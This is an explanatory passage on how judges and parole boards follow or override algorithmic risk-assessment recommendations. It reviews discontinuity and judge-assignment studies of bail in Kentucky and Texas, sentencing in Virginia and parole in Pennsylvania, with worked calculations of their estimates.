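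The law that took effect on 8 June 2011 recommended *lenient bail* (release without posting money) only at the low and moderate risk levels. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

The legislature was asking judges to grant lenient bail much more often. About 90% of cases had low or moderate scores, but judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32% of cases. Albright calculates that a cutoff covering scores below 4, rather than below 14, would have matched their existing practice.

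Comparing scores of 13 and 14 after the reform would not isolate the effect of the recommendation, because the label also changes from moderate to high between those scores. The share of defendants with a previous felony conviction also rises, from about 40% to 60%. This breaks the continuity assumption, since judges might treat such defendants more strictly whatever their label. But both differences predate the reform of June 2011, so Albright subtracts the jump in lenient bail before the reform from the jump after it. The table gives each jump in percentage points, as the rate on the lower-risk side minus the rate on the higher-risk side.

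| Cutoff | What changes there | Jump before the reform | Jump after the reform | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 13 and 14 | Label and felony record, plus the recommendation after the reform | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |
| Between 5 and 6 | Label only | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

Judges granted lenient bail in 16% of cases with a score of 14, so a rise of 6.2 percentage points is an increase of about 40% for marginal cases.

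The law also required judges to consider the risk level. If some had ignored it before, part of the 6.2 points could come from the label's greater influence after the reform. Albright uses the lower cutoff to estimate how often judges had already used the labels. The recommendation is the same on both sides of that cutoff, so she attributes the jump there to the label. The jump was 7.9 points before the reform and 9.9 after, which implies that judges had already used the labels in about 80% of cases (7.9 / 9.9).

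At the higher cutoff, R is the effect of the recommendation, L the effect of the label and F the effect of the difference in felony records. The two jumps are

before: 0.80 L + F = 6.5

after: L + F + R = 12.7

Subtracting the first line from the second gives the effect of the recommendation alone, R = 6.2 − 0.20 L. If L and F cannot be negative, L is between 0 and 6.5 / 0.80 = 8.1, so the recommendation alone raised lenient bail by between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or roughly 30 to 40%. An earlier draft, Albright (2024), reported a 50% increase for marginal cases.

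This range understates the uncertainty because it treats the measured jumps as exact. The 2.0-point difference at the lower cutoff is not statistically significant, so the true share of cases in which judges used the labels could be well above or below 80%. The lower end of the range stays above zero as long as that share was more than about half. The method also assumes that judges used the labels equally often at both cutoffs, and that judges who had ignored the labels would respond to them like the others.

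Less than three months of comparable cases are available from before the reform, because Kentucky changed the tool's point values on 18 March 2011 and moved the high-risk cutoff from 13 to 14. That is too little for a good test of whether the jump was already changing. Few defendants had high scores, and only 22 cases before the reform had a score of 18. Albright therefore plots only scores up to 17, which leaves four values above the cutoff.

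A second method supports the finding that recommendations affect bail decisions. Albright compares the change over time in low-risk and moderate-risk cases with the change in high-risk cases, which got no recommendation. Lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points from a base of 31%. For cases with a score of 13, this method gives a rise of 10.1 percentage points, compared with 6.2 from the cutoff design, so the size of the effect on marginal cases remains uncertain.

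Albright also looks at people facing misdemeanour charges with a score of 0. A judge learns little from a "low" label on someone who so obviously poses a low risk, yet the rate of lenient bail for this group rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

Under the same law, police were to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours. Liu and colleagues note that risk tools are often introduced alongside other reforms, which makes the tools' effects hard to isolate. Albright excluded the offences covered by the new citation rule so that a change in who was arrested would not be mistaken for a change in judges' behaviour.

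Albright's only outcome is the bail decision. The study does not estimate whether the additional lenient decisions led to more missed court dates or arrests, so it cannot show whether judges' overrides did good or harm. Using the cutoff to estimate those effects would also be unreliable, because dividing the change in misconduct by 0.062 would multiply any error in that change by about 16.

### What an override costs the official

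After the reform, judges granted lenient bail in roughly 29% of cases just below the cutoff (16 + 12.7), where the law recommended it, and made harsh overrides in the other 71% or so. According to Albright, the recommendation still changed some decisions because the public puts some of the blame on the state, rather than all of it on the judge, when a defendant is arrested after getting the lenient bail that the state recommended.

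In Albright's model, a judge requires money bail when

p × m > q × d

p is the chance of misconduct under lenient bail, and m is how bad it is for the judge to be blamed for it. q is the chance that money bail leaves the defendant in jail, and d is how bad it is for the judge to jail someone. Under the model's assumptions, a judge who required money bail is not blamed if the defendant pays and then misbehaves, because strictness looks right in hindsight.

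Suppose q is 0.5, d is 1 and m is 5. The judge then requires money bail for anyone whose chance of misconduct is above 10%. If a recommendation of lenient bail halves the blame, m, to 2.5, the threshold rises to 20%. The judge's view of each defendant's risk hasn't changed, but people with a risk between 10% and 20% now get lenient bail.

Albright contrasts this with the idea that recommendations only give judges information. Most judges already used the risk levels, so on that view the reform should have changed little. But judges can't learn from the label "moderate" how likely misconduct is, so they could take a recommendation to release moderate-risk defendants as a sign that misconduct is less likely than they had thought. They may also have followed the recommendation because they respect the legislature or because giving a reason for overriding it takes effort. In a later abstract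 on the Minneapolis Fed's website, Albright says more broadly that the results fit a change in "the cost of certain decisions".

Elections provide more direct evidence that blame affects judges' decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before a competitive partisan election, when a lenient mistake would have hurt them more. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and pretrial misconduct changed little.

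Which people have their recommendations overridden therefore depends on the judge's threshold. Suppose a tool recommends release for 100 defendants. If all were released, 40 would have a 5% chance of misconduct, 30 a 15% chance and 30 a 30% chance. A judge with a threshold of 10% makes 60 harsh overrides, for people whose average risk is 22.5%. With a threshold of 20%, the same judge makes 30, for people whose average risk is 30%.

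The second set of overrides looks better judged, though the judge is no better at recognising risk. An agency that starts requiring written reasons for overrides could see the same apparent improvement. The requirement would also turn some always-takers into compliers, so an effect estimated under the old rules might not apply under the new ones.

### Effects that bypass the decision

A score or recommendation can also affect outcomes without changing the official's decision. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) reports several cases involving RisCanvi, a risk tool used in Catalonia's prisons, in which staff lowered a high score and gave their reasons, but prosecutors later cited the original score when opposing parole. An overridden score could therefore still keep people in prison and so prevent new offences outside.

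Researchers can look for such effects among people for whom the decision does not change at the cutoff. Georgia's parolees with violent or sexual offences may be one such group, because their minimum level of supervision does not depend on their scores. If their supervision is the same at scores 5 and 6 but their arrests jump between the two, the score or its label is probably affecting arrests by some route other than supervision. Finding no jump would be less informative, because officers might still react to the scores of people convicted of property or drug offences.

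If crossing the cutoff seems likely to affect outcomes other than through the official's decision, researchers can report the jump in outcomes without dividing it by the jump in decisions. This measures the total effect of crossing the cutoff. It can help an agency decide where to set the cutoff, but it does not isolate the effect of the official's decision.

### One case that changes the next

All these calculations assume that one person's recommendation doesn't affect another person's outcome. But earlier cases can affect how officials treat later ones. Albright cites the 2023 study by Angelova and colleagues, which found that bail judges became harsher after police arrested an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime.

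*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) models three ways this interference between cases can arise. A judge may follow recommendations more often as they become familiar. A judge with limited capacity may follow fewer high-risk recommendations as their number grows. And a judge who sees the tool make mistakes may trust it less. Raji and Liu developed these models for experiments, but the same behaviour would affect a cutoff design.

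Researchers could check for interference by comparing an officer's decisions after a run of high scores with the same officer's decisions after a run of low ones. This requires records of who decided each case and in what order. It also detects only short-term reactions, so it would miss any change in habits that a permanent policy change might cause.

Interference is most serious when an agency uses a study to decide whether to move a cutoff. Suppose a tool recommends strict supervision for 30 of every 100 parolees and officers follow 75% of those recommendations, so 22.5 people per 100 are under strict supervision. The agency then lowers the cutoff so that the tool recommends strict supervision for 45 of every 100. If the officers have no time for more home visits and follow only half of the recommendations, the number under strict supervision is still 22.5. An estimate from the old cutoff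 would have predicted about 11 more people per 100 under strict supervision and a corresponding change in arrests.

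## What have discontinuity studies found about later offending?

Discontinuity studies of sentencing in Virginia, bail in Texas and parole in Pennsylvania have measured later offending as well as officials' decisions. Defendants just above Virginia's cutoff got longer sentences and had fewer new felony charges, but offending did not fall when the state adopted the tool. In Texas, a new tool led judges to release slightly more people, and nonviolent arrests before trial may have risen a little. In Pennsylvania, arrests on parole fell after the board began to receive forecasts, but the forecasts may not have caused the drop. None of the studies estimates how overrides affected the people who received them.

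### Sentencing at Virginia's low-risk cutoff

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free up prison space, the legislature set a goal of keeping 25% of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison, and a new sentencing commission built a risk tool to select them. This tool is separate from the one Virginia uses before trial. Since July 2002, courts across the state have applied it to people convicted of a drug, theft or fraud felony who have no violent convictions and whose recommended sentence under the state guidelines is jail or prison.

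A probation officer or prosecutor fills in the form after conviction. If the score is below the cutoff, the judge sees a ticked box on the cover page labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". Alternative punishment, or *diversion*, means probation or a similar sentence for someone facing jail. For someone facing prison, it can also mean a shorter term in jail.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges used the tool but often departed from it. In an earlier version (2019), they reported that judges diverted only 44% of the defendants recommended for diversion, so judges overrode these recommendations more often than they followed them. Judges also made lenient overrides, diverting 16% of defendants above the cutoff. The rules make harsh overrides easier, because the ordinary guideline sentence for a low-risk defendant still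 complies with the guidelines and requires no explanation, while judges must usually give written reasons for diverting a high-risk defendant.

Crossing the cutoff raised the chance of incarceration by 6 percentage points and made sentences about 23% longer. In the revised figures in Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023), the increase in sentence length is 1.75 months, on an average sentence of 10.7 months.

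The 2019 paper also compares new felony charges on the two sides of the cutoff. It covers 11,304 people sentenced between July 2002 and June 2004 and measures follow-up from the date of sentencing. The jump is the rate just above the cutoff minus the rate just below it, in percentage points.

| New felony charge within | Rate just below the cutoff | Jump at the cutoff | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
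| 1 year | 18.2% | −2.5 | −7.2 to +2.2 |
| 3 years | 35.2% | −7.7 | −14.2 to −1.2 |
| 7 years | 42.3% | −5.8 | −11.5 to −0.1 |

People just above the cutoff, who got the stricter sentences, had fewer new charges. Stevenson and Doleac wanted to know whether incarceration makes people more likely to offend after release. If it did, the jump in new charges at the cutoff should have become positive in the longer follow-up periods, but it stayed negative for seven years. They also cite a 2018 study by Rose and Shem-Tov, which used a cutoff in a sentencing guidelines score and found no sign that incarceration increased later offending.

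The size of the reduction is harder to believe than its direction. In the sample used for the table, incarceration rose by 6.5 points at the cutoff. About 77% of people just below the cutoff went to jail or prison anyway. If there are no defiers, about 77% of people at the cutoff were always-takers, 6.5% were compliers and the remaining 17% or so were never-takers. If crossing the cutoff affected new charges only by sending compliers to jail or prison, the three-year effect on them would be

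−7.7 / 0.065 = −118 percentage points

No effect can be larger than 100 percentage points. Chance may have exaggerated the jump, since the top of its confidence interval (−1.2) would imply a more believable effect of −18 points. The cutoff also lengthened sentences for always-takers, the people who would have been incarcerated on either side of it. If the compliers got an average term of about 13 months, they account for only about 0.85 of the 1.75 additional months, and always-takers account for the rest. Because the always-takers' outcomes also change at the cutoff, dividing the jump by the share of compliers gives the wrong estimate.

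Stevenson and Doleac avoid this problem by treating sentence length, rather than incarceration, as the decision that changes. They estimate that a longer sentence reduced the chance of a new charge within three years by 35 percentage points, with a standard error of 20. They describe this as the effect of doubling a sentence, but they measured sentence length on a roughly logarithmic scale, where a one-unit increase multiplies a long sentence by about 2.7. Doubling a sentence would therefore reduce the chance by about 25 points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 51 points to a rise of 2.

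A rough calculation also suggests that the true effect is smaller than 7.7 points. Just below the cutoff, 18.2% of people had a new charge within a year, or about 1.5% a month. At that rate, keeping people in custody for another 1.75 months would prevent charges for about 3 in 100 of them, or about 5 in 100 if the rate were twice as high for people who are free. Longer sentences might also deter people from offending later, but the study does not separate deterrence from time in custody.

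The tool predicts new felony convictions, but Stevenson and Doleac found no statistically significant jump in those. Convictions are less common than charges, so a real effect would be harder to detect. Still, a jump that appears in charges but not in convictions is weaker evidence than a jump in both.

The cutoff looks sound, since no recorded characteristic changed significantly there. The largest difference relative to its margin of error was in recent convictions, which were 3 percentage points more common above the cutoff and should have made new charges more likely on that side. Total scores that are multiples of three are especially common, so a density test would be hard to interpret. A more serious concern is that about 30% of people who seemed eligible had no score on file. Staff were less likely to fill in the form when a plea agreement had already fixed the sentence. If they skipped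 it more often for people who would have scored on one side of the cutoff, the two groups could differ in ways the records do not show.

### Why adopting the tool did not reduce offending in Virginia

The comparison at the cutoff covers only people within one range of scores. To estimate the tool's effect on everyone eligible for it, Stevenson and Doleac used a *difference-in-differences* design. They measured how outcomes changed among eligible defendants when the tool was introduced, and subtracted the change among ineligible defendants. The main assumption is that both groups would have followed the same trend without the tool. The result is the estimated effect of showing judges a recommendation, whether or not they follow it.

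In the revised estimates, from 64,675 cases, the share of people with a new felony conviction within three years rose by 0.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.3 to +1.9). The interval excludes a fall of more than 0.3 points. Incarceration rose by 1.0 point (−0.7 to +2.7), so the tool did not free up prison space either. The 2019 version found weak signs that new felony charges fell over five to seven years, but these do not appear in the *Online Appendix*.

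These results are compatible with fewer charges above the cutoff. Suppose judges incarcerated 80% of defendants on both sides of the cutoff before they had the tool, and then 77% of those below it and 83% of those above it. A regression discontinuity design would show a jump of 6 percentage points, but if the two groups are the same size, the overall rate is still 80%. If incarcerating a defendant prevents the same number of offences in either group, total offending does not change.

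The two kinds of estimate differ widely for Virginia's separate tool for sex offences. Crossing its first cutoff raises the top of the guideline range by 50%, and sentences were about 34% longer just above the cutoff. Yet average sentences for rape fell by about 24% after the state adopted the tool. Judges apparently reduced sentences for people below the cutoff by more than they increased them for people above it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gives a judge some protection from public anger, which is similar to Albright's explanation for the changes in Kentucky bail. They did not study reoffending in these cases because most of the people were in prison throughout the follow-up period.

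Moving incarceration from low-risk to high-risk people should still reduce offending if incarceration prevents more offences among the high-risk group. Evidence from another cutoff in Virginia's guidelines supports that assumption. A separate score determines whether the guidelines recommend prison, and Stevenson and Doleac compared people on either side of its cutoff. They found that incarceration prevented new felony charges for about 13 more people per 100 in the highest third of risk scores than in the lowest third.

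The possible gains were small, however. Among people who were not incarcerated, the reconviction rate of the riskiest tenth was only about 14 points higher than that of the safest tenth. Suppose the tool had moved incarceration from 5 of every 100 defendants in the safest tenth to 5 in the riskiest, and incarceration had stopped all their offending for three years. Reconvictions would have fallen by

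5 × 0.14 = 0.7 per 100 defendants

In pairs of people where one was later reconvicted and the other was not, the tool ranked the reconvicted person as higher risk only 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A machine learning model that Stevenson and Doleac built from much more information did so 59% of the time.

Judges also paid less attention to the recommendations over time. The jump in sentences at the cutoff was largest in the first two years, and in most later periods it was not distinguishable from zero. The share of low-risk defendants who got diversion fell from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017. A researcher repeating the study with recent cases might find almost no jump, and so would have no natural experiment.

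### Judges' leniency to young defendants

Another reason offending did not fall is that judges refused to punish young people as the tool implied they should. Being under 30 adds 13 points to the score, while five or more previous terms in adult jail or prison add only 9. But courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency, because they consider young people less responsible for what they do.

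Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants with the same risk score and the same guideline sentence. Judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert defendants under 23 than older ones. The gap was about the same on both sides of the cutoff, so young defendants received fewer harsh overrides and more lenient ones. Their sentences were also about 23% shorter than those of comparable older defendants (*Online Appendix*).

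After the tool was introduced, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and their sentences became about 12% longer. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, the relative increase in incarceration was 15 percentage points, so judges' discretion prevented nearly three-quarters of that increase.

Whether this leniency is a mistake depends on the purpose of the sentence. If the only aim is to prevent crime, it looks like a mistake, because the group being spared reoffends at high rates. If a sentence should also reflect how blameworthy someone is, a judge can agree that a 20-year-old is likely to reoffend and still choose probation. Stevenson and Doleac favour the second explanation and warn that earlier research may have counted such choices as prediction errors.

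They also built their own risk score from court records to test whether judges were picking out defendants who were safer or riskier than the official score suggested. The new score did not predict which recommendations judges would override. Judges may still have relied on facts missing from the records, such as a supportive family.

It is still unclear how much new crime results from judges' leniency toward young people. When Stevenson and Doleac repeated the cutoff comparison for under-23s alone, the reduction in new charges above the cutoff was about as large as for everyone, but the sample was too small for statistical significance. Even a precise estimate would describe only young compliers, who may differ from the young people whose recommendations judges overrode.

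The discretion that led to leniency for young people also widened a racial gap. Black defendants got sentences about 12% longer than other defendants with the same risk score and guideline sentence, according to the *Online Appendix*.

### Bail in Texas and a discontinuity at a date

*The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) examines Travis County, Texas, which includes Austin. Before 14 January 2013, the county had no research-based risk tool apart from a short pilot. From that day, pretrial officers scored most people soon after arrest, using six facts such as age, missed court dates and employment. They sorted each person into a low, moderate or high risk group and often recommended release or detention, but judges could decide otherwise.

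The design compares people booked into jail just before the adoption date of 14 January with people booked just after it, so the cutoff is a booking date instead of a score.

Virginia's score cutoff shows how a recommendation affected people with scores near it, over two years of sentencing. The Texas discontinuity is at a date, so it shows how introducing a tool affected people with all scores at that time. That effect includes cases in which judges followed the tool, overrode it, or would have made the same decision without it.

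An officer can move someone across a score cutoff by changing an answer. Manipulation is less likely with a start date, because hardly anyone can arrange to be arrested a few days later and the county did not publicise the exact date. The greater danger with a start date is that something else changed at the same time. A new police policy in January 2013, for example, would affect everyone on one side of the comparison.

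The table gives estimated percentage-point changes from a working paper version, Sloan and colleagues (2018). The estimates use a straight trend on each side of the cutoff and the range of dates that a standard method selected.

| Outcome | Average, 2011–2015 | Change on 14 January 2013 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without posting money | 62.5% | +4.1 | +0.9 to +7.2 |
| Detention for more than two days | 35.3% | −3.4 | −5.9 to −0.9 |
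| New nonviolent arrest before trial | 10.6% | +1.1 | −0.4 to +2.5 |
| New violent arrest before trial | 1.5% | −0.4 | −1.0 to +0.2 |

The 2025 article reports changes of similar size, a 6.5% increase in release without money and an 8.5% decrease in detention, neither of which lasted more than two months.

About 80% of people booked after the change received a score, but the estimates average over everyone booked. If the tool affected only people with a score, it reduced their detention by about 4.2 points (3.4 / 0.80). Most of the change seems to have come from poor defendants, as we would expect if money bail had been keeping them in jail. Their rate of release without money rose by 6.9 points, compared with 2.0 for other defendants.

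The evidence on arrests is much weaker. If the tool affected nonviolent arrests only by reducing detention, the estimates imply

1.05 / 0.0338 = 31 more people with a nonviolent arrest for every 100 people released because of the tool

But the confidence interval for this figure runs from 11 fewer to 73 more, even if we treat the change in detention as exact. The data are therefore compatible with either no increase in arrests or a large one.

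Sloan and colleagues say they can rule out an increase in violent arrests of more than about 2%. That claim relies on an estimate that uses twice the recommended range of dates. With the recommended range, the confidence interval extends to an increase of about 0.24 points, or 15% of the average rate.

The estimate for nonviolent arrests may also be too small because the tool's effect on judges faded. Their behaviour returned to normal two months after the change, but the comparison uses people booked up to about six months before or after it. Most people in the later group were therefore booked when the tool no longer affected decisions, and a straight line fitted to those six months could miss a short-lived rise in arrests.

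A check using false dates also suggests that the standard errors are too small. Sloan and colleagues repeated the analysis 910 times, pretending that the tool had been introduced on various earlier dates. The real estimate for release without money was larger than 98% of the false ones, and the real fall in detention was larger than about 96%. This supports a real change, but for detention the evidence is weaker than in the original calculation, which gave a probability of less than 1 in 100 that chance alone would produce so large a difference. Bail decisions evidently vary over time for reasons that a comparison of individual defendants doesn't capture.

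The effect may have been short-lived because it depended on the training that judges and pretrial staff received when the tool arrived. Judges may have paid close attention to the scores at first and then gone back to their old habits. Sloan and colleagues note that Stevenson's earlier study of Kentucky also found effects that faded. A court that evaluates a new tool only in its first few months could therefore greatly overestimate the tool's lasting effect.

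### Parole in Pennsylvania and the generalized design

Pennsylvania's parole board began receiving machine learning forecasts in the second half of 2012. For each prisoner, the model predicted an arrest for a violent crime, an arrest for a nonviolent crime, or no arrest, and rated how reliable that prediction was. Berk (2017), in *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions*, concluded that the forecasts probably reduced arrests for both violent and nonviolent crimes.

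Berk used a *generalized regression discontinuity design*. An ordinary design usually fits a line to the average outcome on each side of a cutoff. A generalized design instead fits models suited to outcomes that are categories or counts. Berk and de Leeuw had used one in 1999 to study how California classifies prisoners.

With three possible outcomes, two equations are enough, because the three probabilities must add up to 1. Berk (2016), the working paper version, uses

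log(P(violent arrest) / P(no arrest)) = β0 + β1 After + β2 Date

log(P(nonviolent arrest) / P(no arrest)) = β3 + β4 After + β5 Date

After is 1 for hearings held once most cases had a forecast and 0 for earlier ones. Date is the hearing date, so β2 and β5 allow arrests to rise or fall steadily over time. The discontinuities are β1 and β4. Raising e to the power of each gives the factor by which the odds of that kind of arrest changed.

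The sample was 10,381 people whom the board released at their first parole hearing between 2011 and 2013, and Berk followed them for two years. The odds of a nonviolent arrest under supervision fell to 0.81 times their previous level, and the odds of a violent arrest to 0.66 times. Both changes were statistically significant (p < 0.01), which implies 95% confidence intervals no wider than about 0.69 to 0.95 and 0.48 to 0.91.

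Odds are hard to interpret directly, but we can convert them. Just before the change, the odds against no arrest were about 0.48 for a nonviolent arrest and 0.05 for a violent one. These give

| Outcome on parole | Before the forecasts | After the forecasts | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent arrest | 31.4% | 27.3% | −4.0 |
| Violent arrest | 3.3% | 2.3% | −1.0 |
| No arrest | 65.4% | 70.3% | +5.0 |

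The working paper also reports that 58% of such parolees were arrested within two years, which is hard to reconcile with these rates. Arrests after supervision ended cannot explain the whole difference, because Berk reports that including them added only a few cases.

A larger weakness, which Berk acknowledges, is that the design had no sharp cutoff. Forecasts became available gradually between July and December 2012. Berk tried four starting dates from October to January and got similar results each time. He argues that the gradual start makes the estimates conservative, since some people in each group belonged in the other. But we would also expect similar results at all four dates if arrests had been falling gradually in that period for some other reason.

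The result also depends on the assumption that arrests would otherwise have followed a steady trend. Berk used all the cases from three years, not just those close to the change, because he expected a small effect. When he allowed the trend to curve, the estimates stayed about the same size but became too imprecise to be statistically significant. He found no evidence that a curve fitted the data better. Still, comparing people released a few weeks apart would require a much weaker assumption than a steady three-year trend.

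The estimate compares people released before the change with people released after it. The board chose both groups, so even a perfect estimate would not measure the effect of parole on anyone. If the forecasts worked, they helped the board release safer people but did not make any individual less likely to offend. The figures also leave out prisoners whom the board refused, although most of them will eventually leave prison.

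This explanation holds only if the board changed many of its decisions, and there is little evidence that it did. While the forecasts were being introduced, some arrived too late for the hearing, so Berk could compare cases with and without them. The board released 62% of people at their first hearing when it had no forecast and 58% when it had one. The groups differed somewhat, though, as 54% of people with forecasts in the wider sample had a flag for a violent offence, compared with 34% of those without.

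The clearest difference was among prisoners without that flag for whom the model made a highly reliable prediction of violence. The board released 54% of them when it had no forecast and 39% when it had one. Among prisoners with the flag and the same prediction, it released 40% without a forecast and 41% with one.

Berk also trained a model on decisions made with forecasts and used it to predict what the board would have done in cases without them. The model predicted refusal for 17% of the people whom the board had released, and release for 48% of those it had refused. Berk infers that forecasts might well have changed a substantial number of decisions. Overall, however, the model disagreed with the board in

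0.62 × 17% + 0.38 × 48% = 29% of cases

Models of this kind misclassified about 30% of the board's decisions anyway, so prediction error alone could explain all the disagreements, even if the forecasts had no influence.

If the 4 in 100 prisoners whom the board no longer released each had a 60% chance of arrest, the arrest rate among those released would fall by about 2 points. To get the other 3 points, the board would have had to change 7 or 8 of every 100 parolees, each time releasing someone with a 20% chance of arrest in place of someone with a 60% chance. That is possible, but it would take more skill than the evidence on decisions shows.

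Other changes could have contributed to the results. Berk notes a reviewer's suggestion that one may have been the state's Justice Reinvestment Initiative, a wider reform of corrections. Board members had also received a lot of training in assessing risk, and may have made better use of the information they already had. If so, the project still reduced arrests, but a board that adopted the forecasts without the training might see no benefit.

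### Comparing the studies

The table brings the main results together. Changes are in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets where the studies allow one.

| Study | Where the discontinuity lies | Change in decisions | Change in later offending | Whom the estimate describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stevenson and Doleac, Virginia sentencing, 2002–2004 | Low-risk score cutoff | Incarceration +6.5 above the cutoff, and longer sentences | New felony charge within 3 years: −7.7 (−14.2 to −1.2) | People whose sentence depended on the recommendation |
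| Stevenson and Doleac, Virginia sentencing, 2000–2004 | None (before and after adoption, eligible against ineligible) | Incarceration +1.0 (−0.7 to +2.7) | New felony conviction within 3 years: +0.8 (−0.3 to +1.9) | Everyone eligible for the tool |
| Sloan and colleagues, Texas bail, 2013 | Date of adoption | Detention −3.4 (−5.9 to −0.9) | New arrest before trial: nonviolent +1.1 (−0.4 to +2.5), violent −0.4 (−1.0 to +0.2) | Everyone booked around that date |
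| Berk, Pennsylvania parole, 2011–2013 | Approximate date of adoption | Release from 62% to 58% | Arrest on parole within 2 years: nonviolent −4.0, violent −1.0 (both p < 0.01) | People the board released |

Differences in how much custody changed explain much of the disagreement between studies. At Virginia's cutoff, people on the side that spent more time in custody had fewer new charges. When Virginia adopted the tool, total incarceration hardly changed, and neither did offending. In Texas, detention fell and nonviolent arrests may have risen slightly. All three results fit the idea that people commit fewer offences in the community while they are locked up. Pennsylvania is the exception, because arrests fell by much more than the small change in the release rate would suggest.

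A jump at a cutoff could mislead an agency that wants to know the effect of adopting a tool. Virginia's officials might have seen the jump in sentences and concluded that the tool was keeping low-risk people out of prison, even though overall incarceration had not fallen.

Follow-up periods explain less, but the short one in Texas limits what we can conclude from that study. Sloan and colleagues counted arrests only until the case ended, so they would miss any effect of detention on behaviour after that. If jail costs people their jobs and leads them to offend later, the additional releases could have prevented crimes that the study did not count. There is no sign that sentences had such an effect in Virginia over seven years, but a few days in jail before trial might affect people differently from a long sentence.

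The start of the follow-up period can matter as much as its length. Stevenson and Doleac usually counted from sentencing, so time in custody reduced the chance of a new offence. When they counted three years from release, felony convictions rose by 1.6 points after Virginia adopted the tool (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.7). This was one of many measures, and new charges over the same period did not rise significantly. The increase in convictions is therefore weak evidence of harm, but it does not suggest that the tool reduced reoffending after release.

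The most important gap in the evidence on overrides is in Virginia, where judges rejected more than half of the recommendations for diversion. Stevenson and Doleac simulated a court that followed all of them. Incarceration among eligible defendants fell by 19 percentage points if diversion always meant no time in custody, and by 7 points if people facing prison got a year in jail instead. They considered the same simulation for reoffending too speculative to run. A ban on harsh overrides would keep many people in Virginia out of custody, but its effect on crime would depend mostly on people whom the cutoff estimate leaves out.

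## Can differences between officials reveal what overrides do?

When cases are assigned to officials at random, chance determines whether a case gets an override if some officials would override the tool and others would not. Comparing officials can therefore estimate the effect of overrides on some of the people who receive them, which a cutoff design cannot do. The usual method works only if officials affect people solely through the decision and largely agree about which cases most call for an override. Angelova and colleagues developed a method for bail judges that does not require such agreement. They found that most judges choose whom to release less accurately than the tool would, but this is a measure of the judges' skill, not of the effect of any particular override.

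### Two officials with similar cases

Suppose a tool recommends standard supervision for a large group of parolees. A lottery divides the group between two officials, who set supervision levels but don't supervise anyone themselves. Official A overrides the tool to impose stricter supervision in 30% of cases, and official B does so in 10%. Within a year, 50% of A's parolees and 52% of B's are arrested again.

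Suppose also that A would move up everyone whom B would move up. The cases then fall into three groups: 10% whom both officials would move up, 70% whom neither would, and 20% whom only A would. People in the first two groups get the same decision from either official, so the whole difference in arrests comes from the 20%:

effect of strict supervision = (50 − 52) / (0.30 − 0.10) = −10 percentage points

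Economists call this an *instrumental variable* design. The instrument is something that changes the decision by chance and affects the outcome only through that decision. Here, the instrument is the official assigned to the case. The fuzzy design uses the same formula, with the cutoff as its instrument, but its estimate leaves out overridden cases. Comparing officials gives an estimate for the 20% who would receive a harsh override from A but not from B, and they make up two-thirds of A's overrides.

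The other third are people B would also move up, and the comparison doesn't measure the effect on them. They may be the clearest cases for an override. An agency could use the estimate to predict what would happen if A used overrides as sparingly as B, but not what would happen if it banned them.

Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie (2025), in *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics*, count at least 136 studies that use this design, on subjects from bail to foster care and patents. When there are many officials, researchers estimate each official's tendency and relate it to the outcomes of that official's cases. They have to leave each case out when they calculate the tendency assigned to it. Otherwise the decision in that case, which reflects what the official noticed about the person, would affect the instrument for that case and bring back some of the selection bias.

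Even large samples can give imprecise estimates. Chyn and colleagues analyse 91,282 cases from weekend bail hearings before 146 judges in Miami-Dade County, Florida. They estimate that releasing a defendant before trial lowers the chance of conviction by 43 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3 to 83 points. Their estimate is for release in general, and a study of overrides would have to divide the cases by the tool's recommendation, leaving fewer in each comparison.

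### Assignment by chance

The first assumption is that officials receive similar cases. It fails if experienced officers take the difficult parolees, or if some officers specialise in sex offences. Many courts rotate judges by shift, so researchers compare only judges who could have drawn the same shift. They then check whether a judge's tendency is related to defendants' characteristics, such as age and criminal record. The Georgia parole study cites random assignment of officers but does not use it in this way.

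Comparing cases with the same recommendation also requires the tool to produce that recommendation before the official can influence it. Suppose official A fills in the risk assessments and raises the scores of the parolees who worry A most, so that the tool recommends strict supervision for them. Those parolees are then no longer in the group recommended for standard supervision, so A's remaining cases in that group look safer than official B's before either official has overridden anything.

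This approach also requires officials to differ in how often they override. If an agency tightly limits overrides, as Virginia does for its pretrial officers, researchers have little variation to study.

### Officials who affect people in other ways

The second assumption, *exclusion*, is that the official affects the outcome only through the decision being studied. This is hard to defend when a parole officer sets a person's supervision level and then supervises them. An officer who often raises the level may also give more drug tests and report more lapses.

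Suppose A and B are officers of this kind, and A's vigilance raises the arrest rate of everyone on A's caseload by 3 points, whatever their level. A's rate becomes 53% instead of 50%, and the formula gives

(53 − 52) / (0.30 − 0.10) = +5 percentage points

Strict supervision still reduces arrests by 10 points among the 20%, but the design now suggests that it increases them.

Exclusion is more plausible for bail judges, who usually see a defendant for a few minutes and often don't handle the rest of the case. It can still fail if, to use an example from Chyn and colleagues, the judge who decides on release also decides whether the defendant gets a court-appointed lawyer. They point out that such influences don't bias the estimate if they are unrelated to the tendency under study. For example, officers may differ in how often they test for drugs, but if those who override often test no more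 than the others, the differences cancel out on average.

### Officials who disagree about whom to override

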